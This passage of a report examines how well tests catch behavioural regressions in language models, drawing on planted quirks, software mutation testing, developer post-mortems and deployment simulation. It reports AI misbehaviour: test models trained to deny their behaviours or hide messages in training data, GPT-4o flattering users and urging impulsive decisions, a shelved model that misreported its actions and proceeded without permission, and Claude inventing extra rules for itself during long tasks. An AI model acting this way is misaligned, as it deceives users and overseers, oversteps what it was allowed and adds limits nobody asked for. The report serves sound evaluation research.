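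Reweighting also can't correct for planted changes that are easier to find than natural ones of the same type. Suppose the test finds half of the narrow planted changes, but only because the models leak training text, and would find a quarter of the narrow natural ones. The overall detection rate for natural regressions then falls from 31% to 23%.

### More realistic test cases

The simplest way to reduce the traces of narrow training is to mix ordinary text into the training data. Minder and colleagues found that adding one ordinary text for every ten training documents greatly reduced the traces. With equal numbers of each, their agents could no longer reliably identify even the subject of the training. In one of the three models, the added text also made the model learn the planted false facts less strongly, so its traces may have shrunk partly because the planted change was weaker.

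Szablewski and colleagues avoided this complication by adjusting the training until the quirks appeared about equally often in the models they compared. They used an *activation oracle*, a model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity, to test models trained on equal parts quirk-related and ordinary data. Adding the ordinary data made the quirk harder to identify in two of eight comparisons, easier in two, and made little difference in four. The added data can also introduce other changes. When Wang and colleagues mixed in a chat dataset full of formatted answers, 11.1% of the resulting models' reasoning used bullet lists, compared with 1.5% for the original. They recommend adding chat data only for a specific reason.

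Wang and colleagues suggest averaging the altered model with its original instead:

merged weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × altered weights.

The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and q runs from 0 (the original) to 1 (the altered model). In one model with the age bias, reducing q to 0.8 left the bias about as common as before, and the bias fell below the required level only when q was 0.6 or lower. Meanwhile, the model's medical accuracy and reasoning style moved back towards the original's. A developer could also lower q in steps to produce weaker versions of the same planted regression, as long as someone measures how often each one shows the behaviour.

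Planting the change during the model's ordinary training imitates a natural regression more closely. Szablewski and colleagues did this with OLMo 2, an open model whose training data are public. They repeated the training stage in which the model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected replies, but altered or added some pairs so that the preferred reply showed the quirk. The activation oracle identified the quirk in 10.8% of attempts on these models, compared with 41.1% for all the directly trained models. The goblins arose in a similar way. A developer could go further and deliberately put a slightly flawed reward back into a training run. The developer would then know the cause of any regression but would still have to find out how the model's behavior had changed.

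Repeating a training stage takes a lot of compute. Szablewski and colleagues used less compute to make quirks hard to identify by training a fresh model on the replies of one that already had the quirk. The oracle's success rate fell to 16.3%. But a planted change that is harder to find is not necessarily more like a natural one, and nobody compared these quirks with natural regressions. The models in their study were also tiny by current standards, with about a billion weights, and the quirks were harmless.

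Developers can avoid planting regressions by comparing *checkpoints*, the copies of a model saved during training. The differences between checkpoints are natural, and a gradual change gets stronger from one checkpoint to the next. OpenAI tracked goblin mentions over the course of training this way, but only after people had noticed them. When no one has noticed a regression beforehand, developers don't know which ones the checkpoints contain, so they can't tell how many a test misses.

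Past incidents come with a partial list of known regressions. A developer can keep the model versions from before and after each incident and check whether a new test flags the change. For a fair trial, the people who run the test should not write the description of the target behaviour with the incident in mind, because a test for "mentions goblins" would succeed easily without showing whether anyone would have thought to look for it. The training data of the models used in the test may also include accounts of well-known incidents. A collection of incidents contains only the regressions that somebody noticed, so it probably has too few small, diffuse ones.

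### What planted changes make possible

Planted changes remain the most practical way to measure how much a test misses, because researchers know which changes the test should find. Software engineers plant faults in programs for the same reason.

Researchers can also repeat the trial as often as they like. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 13 configurations of their agent 16 times on each of 56 models, for a total of more than 11,000 investigations. Human auditors cannot repeat an investigation once they have learned the answer, and a developer may have only a few real incidents.

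Some behaviours are so rare or harmful that a developer would want to know that a test can catch them before a real model shows them. For example, one *AuditBench* model inserts hidden messages into its output only when the context suggests that it is producing training data for other models.

Planted changes can be harder to find than natural ones. Francis Rhys Ward's *Three types of model organism* distinguishes models that imitate how a fault might arise in real training from *worst-case* models, which make the problem as difficult as possible. Ward counts *AuditBench* among the latter. The hope is that a method that succeeds on a worst-case model will also succeed on a real one, which requires the planted change to be at least as hard to find in every respect that matters. The *AuditBench* models were trained to deny their behaviours, which makes them harder to investigate than a model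 that openly mentions goblins, but those that leak their training text are easier to investigate.

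## How well do planted faults stand in for real ones in software testing?

Software engineers have planted faults in programs since the 1970s to find out how good their tests are. Unlike developers of language models, they also have large collections of real faults to compare with the planted ones. These comparisons show that planted faults are a useful guide for improving tests, but that some common kinds of real faults are unlike any that the usual tools plant.

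### Mutation testing

*Mutation testing* grades a test suite (a collection of tests for one program) by making a small change to the program and running the tests again. The changed copy is a *mutant*, and the suite catches it if at least one test fails. Lecture notes on *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?*, a paper discussed below, use a function called min, which returns the smaller of two numbers:

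```
if (a < b)
    return a;
return b;
```

The table shows what the function and three mutants return for two inputs. The right answer is 1 both times.

| Version | min(1, 2) | min(2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 |
| "<" changed to ">" | 2 (caught) | 2 (caught) |
| First two lines deleted | 2 (caught) | 1 (missed) |
| "<" changed to "≤" | 1 (missed) | 1 (missed) |

The *mutation score* is the share of mutants that a suite catches. A suite that checks only min(2, 1) catches one of the three, and a suite that checks only min(1, 2) catches two. No test can catch the last mutant, because it handles only equal numbers differently and still returns the same value. Such *equivalent mutants* should not count against a suite, but no general procedure can identify all of them. The self-promotion instruction that Bloom failed to detect may similarly have left behaviour unchanged.

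A test that checks only min(1, 2) catches both catchable mutants, but it would also pass a function that always returned the first number. A high score is reassuring only if tests that catch small planted changes also catch the mistakes programmers make. In 1978, DeMillo and colleagues proposed that tests sensitive enough to catch simple errors will also catch more complex ones, an idea they called the *coupling effect*. Researchers call a real fault *coupled* to a mutant if tests that catch the mutant also tend to catch the fault.

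### Comparisons with recorded bugs

In *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005) studied Space, a European Space Agency program of about 5,900 lines with 38 real faults that its developers had corrected. They ran 5,000 random suites of 100 tests each on the real faults and on a tenth of the possible mutants, which are copies of the program with a planted fault. On average, a suite caught 75% of the mutants and 77% of the real faults.

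They also tested seven small programs in which experienced engineers had planted faults by hand and tried to make them realistic. The average suite caught 90% to 99% of the mutants, depending on the program, but only 63% to 93% of the hand-planted faults. The engineers' faults were harder to catch partly because the researchers who collected them had removed the easy ones. Those researchers discarded about 38% of the original faults because too many tests caught them, and another 18% because too few did. The detection rate for the remaining faults therefore depends as much on this filter as on the tests.

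Equal averages do not show that a suite with a higher mutation score catches more real faults. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) examined this in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, using 357 real faults from five large Java programs and 230,000 mutants. For each fault, they had the code before and after the fix, with unrelated edits removed, and the developers' tests with and without the one that exposed the fault. They counted the fault as coupled if adding that test also caught a mutant that the other tests had missed.

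By this measure, 73% of the real faults were coupled to at least one mutant. But some of the added tests ran lines of code that no earlier test had run, and such tests usually catch extra mutants whether or not those mutants resemble the fault. Only 59% of the added tests that ran no new lines caught an extra mutant.

That left 95 faults coupled to no mutant. Just and colleagues judged that better mutation tools could imitate 32 of them, for example by swapping two arguments of a function. They saw no practical way to imitate the other 63:

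| Kind of real fault | Number | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or oversimplified algorithm | 37 | The fix had to rework the method of solving the problem |
| Superfluous code | 7 | The program handled a special case that needed no special handling |
| Similar but wrong function | 5 | The program looked up a percentage instead of a cumulative percentage |
| Fault that depends on context | 4 | One place in the program lacked a check for missing data that existed elsewhere |
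| Numerical error | 4 | The program multiplied two tiny numbers and got zero |
| Misuse of a library | 3 | The program used lookup keys that the library could not compare reliably |
| One specific wrong value | 3 | A table of symbols contained the wrong character |

Most of these faults were mistakes about how to solve the problem, so a tool that alters one symbol or deletes one statement will rarely reproduce them, no matter how many mutants it makes.

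### The dispute over suite size

Just and colleagues also generated about 35,000 test suites automatically and found that those with higher mutation scores were more likely to catch the real fault. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) objected that larger suites catch more faults of both kinds, planted and real. For *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, they drew thousands of random suites for real faults in Java and C programs. When the suites varied in size, most correlations between mutation score and detection of the real fault were between 0.35 and 0.75. Among suites of the same size, they fell to roughly 0.05 to 0.20.

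This seems to be because most mutants behave very differently from any particular fault. For half of the faults, at least one mutant behaved almost identically, with a similarity of 0.9 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. But only about 1% of all mutants had a similarity above 0.5, so these hardly affected the overall score.

Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, a group that included several of the 2014 researchers, replied that fixing the size makes the correlation misleadingly small. A suite either catches the fault or does not, and the correlation between such a yes-or-no result and a continuous score has a ceiling below 1. If a share p of the suites catch the fault and the scores follow a normal distribution, the ceiling is

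maximum correlation = exp(−z²/2) / √(2πp(1 − p)),

where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p. The ceiling is 0.80 when half of the suites catch the fault and 0.58 when 90% do. For one Java fault, 23 of the 6,068 available tests exposed it, so a random tenth of the tests included at least one of them 91% of the time. The ceiling was then 0.56, and the observed correlation was 0.31. The ceiling therefore explains part of the low figure, but not all of it.

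The two groups agree more about practice than about correlations. Papadakis and colleagues found that, among test suites of the same size, the 10% with the highest mutation scores caught the real fault more often than the average suite, by about 11 percentage points for Java and 46 for C. These averages appear to cover only the faults with a significant improvement, which excludes 40% of the Java faults and 13% of the C faults. Chen and colleagues compared ways of choosing the same number of tests and found that choosing tests that caught new mutants worked better than choosing at random. The best method was to choose tests that ran new lines until none were left, then tests that caught new mutants. Mutants are therefore a good guide to which test to add next, but the mutation score is a weak measure of how many real faults a suite will catch.

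### Inserted bugs and fuzzing tools

Fuzzing tools look for security flaws by feeding a program vast numbers of generated inputs until one makes it crash. In *LAVA*, Dolan-Gavitt, Hulin and colleagues (2016) measured how many bugs such tools miss by automatically inserting large numbers of bugs they called realistic into programs. Many popular tools found only 2% of them, according to NYU Tandon's *Building a Better Computer Bug Finder*.

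Researchers then adopted LAVA-M, a set of four small programs with inserted bugs, as a standard test. *Adaptive Grey-Box Fuzz-Testing with Thompson Sampling* (2018) explains that each bug crashes the program only if four bytes at a certain place in the input match a particular random value. A tool that guesses all four bytes together has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of being right on each try. If the tool splits the comparison and can tell when each byte is right, it needs at most 256 guesses per byte, or 1,024 in all. It can also copy the value from the program's code.

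*Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) reports that relatively simple techniques could by then find every bug in LAVA-M. The early failures and later successes both depended on this one pattern, so neither showed how well the tools would find real bugs. For example, in *Industrial Oriented Evaluation of Fuzzing Techniques* (2021), the newer fuzzer QSYM found 82 times more LAVA-M bugs than the older AFL, but only 26% of the real bugs in a collection from Google.

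*Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) describes an experiment that ran eight fuzzers on 20 programs and used more than 80 years of processor time. The researchers found that recent versions of LAVA insert bugs that are harder to find but still differ significantly from real ones.

### Mutants of neural networks

A neural network's behaviour comes mostly from training, so a tester can plant a fault either before or after training. DeepCrime, a tool from 2021, plants faults before training. Its developers collected real mistakes from programmers' forums, code repositories and interviews, and turned them into 24 kinds of change, such as mislabelling some of the training data or lowering the learning rate. Each faulty version, called a mutant, then has to be trained from scratch. DeepMutation++ alters a network that is already trained, for instance by adding noise to its weights or switching off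 some of its units. Altering a trained network takes much less time. MuFF, a later tool that does this, produces mutants about 61 times faster than DeepCrime.

Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, compared DeepCrime and DeepMutation++ on 86 real faults in small image, text and data classifiers. They trained the corrected and the faulty version of each network five times. For every test input, they calculated how often the corrected network was right and the faulty one wrong, which is the probability of a negative flip. They did the same for each mutant. With m and f as the flip probabilities for the mutant and the real fault on one input, and sums over all inputs,

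coupling strength = Σ min(m, f) / Σ m

overlap = Σ min(m, f) / Σ max(m, f).

Suppose that on three inputs the mutant flips the answer with probabilities 0.8, 0.2 and 0, and the real fault does so with 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6. The coupling strength is 1, because the real fault causes failures at least as often as the mutant on every input where the mutant causes any. The overlap is only 0.5, because the real fault causes more failures than the mutant on the second and third inputs.

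Mutants planted before training were closer to the real faults. They had the higher typical coupling strength for 56 of the 86 faults, counting ties in their favour, and the higher overlap for 64. Most of DeepCrime's kinds of change had a median coupling strength between 0.5 and 0.6. But their median overlap was only about 0.15 to 0.25, so even the more realistic mutants mostly failed on different inputs from the real fault, or at different rates. The match was even worse for faults in the training data, where overlap stayed below 0.4 even for the best mutants.

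Part of DeepCrime's advantage may come simply from retraining. Yan and colleagues showed that two networks of the same design disagree on some inputs when they start from different random values. These disagreements are probably most common on hard inputs. The real faulty networks and DeepCrime's mutants were both retrained, so both would show such disagreements, while DeepMutation++ altered the reference network directly. Retraining the correct network without adding a fault, then measuring its overlap with the real faults, would show how much of the resemblance comes from retraining.

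### Where the analogy breaks down

Researchers could measure how well mutants represent real faults in ordinary programs because the real faults were available in a usable form. Just, Jalali and Ernst (2014) published *Defects4J*, an archive of real Java bugs, each with the code before and after its fix. Such archives are harder to build for neural networks. Ahmed and colleagues cite a study in which researchers could reproduce only about 3% of the faults reported on two popular programming sites. No comparable public archive exists for regressions between versions of a language model. The share of natural regressions that is coupled to planted ones is therefore unknown, and the 73% for Java programs can't be used to estimate it.

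Regressions in language models also vary in degree. A test of ordinary code usually passes or fails, so one failure is enough to detect a mutant, whereas a rise in flattery from 4% to 7% takes hundreds of scenarios to detect. Ahmed and colleagues' measures would still apply, since they work with probabilities. A developer with the model versions from before and after a known regression could run the same scenarios on them and on a model with a planted regression, then calculate the overlap. Each version would have to answer every scenario many times, and a null comparison would show how much overlap arises by chance.

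The third difference, the difficulty of isolating a regression's cause, is the hardest to work around. Just and colleagues reduced each bug they kept to the few lines that fixed it, and dropped 80 of their 437 reproducible faults because they could not isolate the fix. An update to a language model may change the training data, the rewards and the system prompt together, and its developer often corrects a regression by going back to the old version or training a new one. Neither remedy shows which change was responsible, so researchers can seldom plant the same cause again and see whether the same regression follows.

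Several lessons still hold despite these differences, because they concern how people plant and count faults. A developer comparing two regression tests by how many planted changes they find should give both the same number of scenarios, since a larger test will find more regressions, both planted and natural. The developer should also report how many planted changes were discarded as too easy or too hard. If a test suddenly starts to find nearly all the planted changes, the most likely explanation may be a shortcut like the one in LAVA-M. The leaked training text in some *AuditBench* models provides one.

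The neural-network results also suggest that planting a cause, such as a flawed reward, is better than planting a symptom. This evidence comes from small classifiers and may not hold for chatbots. Even so, a planted cause can produce unexpected behaviour, like the goblins, that nobody would have thought to describe and plant directly.

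## Why did tests miss regressions that reached users?

Language-model regressions have no public archive like the one for Java bugs, but developers sometimes publish *post-mortems*, accounts of what went wrong after a fault reached users. The best documented come from OpenAI and Anthropic. In some cases, tests missed the fault because nobody had tested for the behaviour, the tests used the wrong inputs, an average hid the fault, or it lay outside the tested system. In others, managers overruled a warning. The post-mortems don't report rerunning these incidents with automatically generated scenarios, so we can only infer whether such scenarios would have helped.

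### No test for the behaviour

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. In a first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed its focus on short-term feedback. The company published a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

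The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI also tested the combined model with offline evaluations of mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and with safety tests that mostly concerned malicious users. Expert testers talked to the model, and a small number of users received it in an *A/B test*, which compares how people respond to two versions. The offline results generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the new version. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage it and its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

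The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same signal that the update had added as a reward. A model trained to earn good ratings should score well on them whether users are responding to better answers or to flattery.

OpenAI watched early use and user feedback for two days after the release, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then started adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems, even when the evidence is only qualitative.

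A generator could probably have produced a usable sycophancy test in hours, but only if someone had asked for one. Developers can rely less on one person's foresight if they generate a test for every behaviour their written rules discourage, or use a ready-made list such as Petri Bloom's, which includes delusional sycophancy.

Steven Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, asks in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now* what a sycophancy test would have shown. The answer depends partly on how sycophantic the previous version was. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, the March version that OpenAI restored had sycophancy problems of its own. A test with a fixed pass mark might therefore have failed both versions, and only a comparison on the same scenarios would have shown that the update made sycophancy worse.

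No list of known worries would have included frequent mentions of goblins. OpenAI first measured a rise in these mentions after launching GPT-5.1, but found the cause only after a larger rise with GPT-5.4. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training. Employees who tried GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, noticed the problem immediately, and OpenAI added an instruction there to suppress the mentions. OpenAI also removed the reward that had caused them and filtered creature words out of its training data, but these changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which mentioned goblins and gremlins more often in use than GPT-5.4 had.

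Software could compare how often two versions use every word, so nobody would have to think of checking for "goblin" beforehand. Suppose again that one reply in 10,000 mentioned a goblin before the 175% rise. With a Bonferroni correction for 50,000 words, detecting the rise would take about 400,000 replies from each version, compared with 96,000 for a test of that word alone. Someone would still have to notice "goblin" in a long list of mostly harmless changes.

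### Warnings that developers overruled

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the new GPT-4o felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against favourable numbers and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation republished by Khaleej Times, quotes employees who recall a more specific warning. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said the team found the version too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, some employees had considered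 sycophancy but had no measurement of it to weigh against the A/B test.

A generator would probably have helped most here. The testers could have described what bothered them in a paragraph, and OpenAI could have run both versions on scenarios generated from that description before deciding whether to release the update. It might still have released it, because developers sometimes release a model despite a regression they have measured.

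In March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code, its coding agent, from high to medium because long waits sometimes made the program appear frozen. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, internal tests had shown slightly worse results at medium effort and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most users stayed on the default, and on 7 April it reversed the change. The tests had correctly shown that quality would fall, but Anthropic had misjudged how much quality its users would give up for speed. Testing more scenarios would not have corrected that misjudgment.

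OpenAI published the regressions in a more recent update alongside the release. On 29 October 2026 it replaced GPT-6 Luna, the model behind free ChatGPT accounts, with a version meant to be briefer and less flattering. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the new version had higher rates of factual error on all six of OpenAI's measures. The other published results also fell:

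| Measure | 7 October version | 29 October version |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, adjusted for length | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 |
| Average reply length, in characters | 3,361 | 2,970 |

OpenAI gives a standard error of about 0.97 points for the new version's MentalHealthBench score. If the old version's standard error was similar and the two scores were independent, the fall is about 2.2 standard errors, which chance alone would rarely produce. The new version still made fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Luna, the model from August, so whether the update counts as a regression in accuracy depends on which earlier version it is compared with.

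### Faults outside the tested system

Users can receive worse answers even when nobody has changed the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how three faults in the systems that run Claude overlapped in August and September 2025.

| Fault | Effect on users | Start | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | Worse answers from Sonnet 4 | 5 August | Fix deployed from 4 September |
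| Anthropic misconfigured some servers | Stray Thai or Chinese characters and obvious errors in code | 25 August | Rolled back on 2 September |
| New code exposed a fault in a compiler, the software that prepares programs for the chips | The most probable next token sometimes disappeared from consideration | Late August | Rolled back from 4 to 12 September |

Anthropic normally checks such changes with benchmarks, safety tests and performance measures. Engineers also try the system by hand, and a small "canary" group receives each change first. None of these checks revealed the faults. Users began complaining in early August, but their reports were hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback, and Anthropic began investigating only when the complaints persisted into late August. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read.

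The compiler fault was especially hard to reproduce. It appeared only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a server handles together), and it could depend on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt might succeed once and fail the next time. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the fault until August, when Anthropic removed the workaround because it believed it had fixed the underlying problem.

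Generated scenarios would probably have missed these faults if Anthropic had run them on correctly configured servers, so where a test runs matters more here than who writes it. Anthropic now plans to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve its users. It also added a simple automatic check for the stray characters, which doesn't require a judge.

Anthropic says its tests missed the degradation partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A coding agent that writes one wrong symbol may notice and correct it, so the finished program still passes. A generator might also have helped here, by producing scenarios that require long exact copying. These should be more sensitive to such faults because a single wrong token makes the answer wrong. This too is an inference, but Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken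 ones.

The software around a model can also cause regressions. The reduced reasoning in Claude Code was one of three changes that prompted complaints in the spring of 2026, and none of them affected the *API*, the interface through which other companies' programs use Claude. Running Bloom on Claude through the API would have found no regression, however good the scenarios were. The test needed to run inside the product, as Dish allows with Petri.

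### Regressions hidden by averages

The misrouting fault at first affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spreads traffic across servers made it much more common, and in the worst hour, two days later, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. Complaints rose sharply on the day of the change, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them to it. About 30% of people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message misrouted. Some were affected much more than others, because the system tended to send a user's later messages to the same wrong server.

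An invented example shows how an average can hide such a fault. Suppose requests normally fail 10% of the time, but misrouted ones fail 20% of the time. Testing the two kinds of server separately takes about 200 requests to each to detect the difference reliably. In a random sample of all traffic, with 0.8% of requests misrouted, the failure rate rises by only 0.08 points, and detecting that rise takes about 2.2 million requests before the fault and as many after it. Reporting results by type of server would therefore reveal the fault with far fewer requests than generating more scenarios would.

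OpenAI used this approach when users complained in autumn 2025 that Codex had got worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the Codex team ran evaluations on each type of hardware, found slightly worse results on some older machines, and removed those machines. The team also checked whether user retention varied with hardware, and found some support for the same conclusion. Separately, it found a bug in how the system restricts the model's choice of tokens, which affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The team later confirmed that this bug explained users' reports of replies that switched languages mid-sentence.

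The team found no single large cause, but part of the decline may have come from a change in use. When a session grows too long, Codex replaces the conversation with a summary and continues. The team's evaluations confirmed that results get worse each time this happens in a session, and a growing share of sessions were using the feature. The average user can then receive worse answers even if the system performs exactly as before on any given input. Comparing two versions on a fixed set of scenarios cannot detect this, because D is zero on every scenario. To detect it, the developer has to keep updating the mix of scenarios to match current use, which a generator could do easily using recent statistics on session length.

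### Tests on the wrong inputs

Anthropic's second change to Claude Code in the spring of 2026 failed only in sessions that users resumed after more than an hour, which most tests would not include. From 26 March, the program was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once when a user resumed such a session, to make resuming cheaper. Because of a bug, it kept deleting reasoning at every later turn. Claude kept working but increasingly without a record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive.

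The change had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce, and one of them hid it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released a fix on 10 April. It now wants more of its staff to use the exact version that customers have.

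Bloom varies who the simulated user is and what the user wants, but its conversations never include an hour's pause. A generator could easily simulate one by changing the program's clock, but someone would have to specify in its instructions that idle time matters. A more promising approach would be to give the generator the code change and ask in which situations the change might cause failures.

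Anthropic later tried something similar by having its automatic code reviewer re-examine the faulty changes. The reviewer found the bug when it used Claude Opus 4.7 and had access to all the relevant code, but not when it used Opus 4.6. This is encouraging, but Anthropic already knew which changes contained the bug, and it does not report how many false warnings the reviewer would raise on sound changes. It also did not release Opus 4.7 until three weeks after the bug.

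The third change was an instruction in the system prompt. Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, so on 16 April Anthropic told Claude Code to use at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in a final reply, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. After users complained, Anthropic removed the prompt's lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

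Anthropic does not report how many evaluations it ran or their margins of error, so the one drop that counts against that instruction may be due to chance. Chance is less likely because the drop appeared in both models, though the two results are not fully independent if the tasks were the same. Withdrawing the instruction was still sensible because restoring the old prompt took little effort.

Automatically generated tests would probably have helped here, because the instruction affected every session and Anthropic mainly needed a wider range of coding tasks. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It has also promised longer trial periods and gradual releases for changes that might reduce quality.

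A newer complaint is that Claude sometimes invents extra rules for itself during a very long task and keeps following them after they have stopped being useful. According to Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged the problem in November 2026, found it in both Fable 5 and Opus 5.5, and is working on a correction. Infobae reports no comparison with earlier models, so this may be a regression or an old weakness that longer tasks have exposed. Either way, a test limited to five turns, like Bloom's for delusional sycophancy, would be unlikely to reveal it.

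### What the record leaves out

These cases cannot show how often tests catch regressions. That would require

detection rate = caught before release / (caught before release + noticed in use + never noticed).

Post-mortems cover only some of the regressions that people noticed in use, so they can't show what share of regressions developers caught. If developers let ten regressions through, they could have caught ten others, for a detection rate of 50%, or 990 others, for a rate of 99%, and the public record could look the same. Regressions that nobody noticed would lower both rates by an unknown amount.

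Users found most of these regressions because a regression that a test catches in time rarely leads to a post-mortem. The record therefore does not show that users are better than tests at finding faults.

OpenAI disclosed one such catch in September 2026, when it cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) reports that the model was less lazy but had become worse in two respects. It was not always honest about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) adds that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in OpenAI's tests. This shows that a developer's tests can find a serious natural regression, but one disclosed success does not show how many others there were.

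Even a developer's own investigation can miss a fault. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by the Codex user johnzfitch, reports that a security feature shipped in version 0.43 on 1 October 2025 caused a regression. The Codex team published its findings a month later without identifying this fault, although it had run evaluations on every version since 0.40. The user reported the cause on 8 January 2026, 14 weeks after the release.

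Many other incidents can't be classified because the reports contain too little information. In *Possible residual image quality degradation after June 18-19 incident*, a customer passes on Google's notice that a configuration error had made some of Gemini's images blurry for about 15 hours in June 2026. The customer suspected that the problem had continued after Google declared it solved. *Potentital Regression in Gemini 3.6, 3.1 pro* is a user's complaint that the models reopen settled points and ignore constraints they have acknowledged. This could be a real regression or ordinary errors that one person happened to notice. When OpenAI opened an incident called *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) on 27 October, its first notice gave no cause.

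Users also cannot tell an accidental regression from a deliberate change. In June 2026 Anthropic secretly limited Claude's answers to some questions about language-model research, to stop people from using it to build rival models. Infobae reports that Anthropic withdrew the limits after two days and admitted that it should have told users. The answers got worse, but Anthropic intended the change, so it was not an accidental regression.

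The record also over-represents faults that are easy to see. Anyone who asks a question in English will notice Thai characters in the reply, but one person would find it almost impossible to notice a rise in flattery from 4% to 7%. Complaints are also more likely to lead to a post-mortem when they come from influential users. Fortune (2026) reports that before Anthropic explained the problems with Claude Code, subscribers had cancelled and a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". A regression that affected only speakers of a less common language might never produce such pressure.

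## Do pre-release comparisons predict what changes after release?

Measuring how often pre-release test results match what happens after release requires a fixed list of behaviours, a forecast for each, and a count of each in real traffic, whether or not anyone complains. Post-mortems can't provide this measurement. Williams and colleagues made it at OpenAI for successive GPT-5 models, using a method they call *deployment simulation*.

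### Replaying conversations with the candidate

The researchers take recent conversations between users and the incumbent model, pick user messages at random, and cut each conversation off after the chosen message. The candidate model then writes the next reply. For example, if a user of GPT-5.2 asked for help with a tax form and then asked where one of the figures came from, the replay could stop at the second question, and GPT-5.4 would answer it.

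GPT-5 Thinking, acting as a judge, checks each new reply for 20 unwanted behaviours. Eleven concern disallowed content, such as hateful text or encouragement of emotional dependence. Most of the others are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing tool results. The share of replies that show a behaviour is the forecast of its rate after release. Once the candidate is released, the same judge applies the same instructions to its replies to real users, and the researchers compare the two rates.

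This tests predictive validity on natural changes, since the changes came from OpenAI's ordinary training and the outcomes from real use. The list also includes behaviours that became rarer or hardly changed, so both false alarms and misses count against the method. However, the same judge scores the forecast and the outcome. If it labels warmth as manipulation in both, the forecast can be accurate without measuring manipulation.

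Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, of which 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, when GPT-5.4 was in use but nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect, so these are weaker evidence, because knowing an outcome can influence choices about method.

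### The direction of change

OpenAI's usual test for disallowed content, Challenging Prompts, consists of real user messages that earlier models answered badly. Williams and colleagues compared its predictions with the simulation's for nine kinds of content over three updates, for a total of 27 cases. In each case, they checked whether each method correctly predicted a rise or fall in the real rate.

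| Size of the real change | Cases | Simulation right | Challenging Prompts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Smaller | 14 | 8 | 9 |

The simulation did much better than Challenging Prompts on large changes, though the gap is less certain than it looks. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concern extremism, where every version had a failure rate of 0.0%, so the test predicted no change. The real rate went from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies, then to 0.8, then to 4.6. A test that every version passes cannot reveal a regression, but this is a different fault from predicting a change in the wrong direction. In the ten cases that don't concern extremism, the simulation was right in nine and Challenging Prompts in seven.

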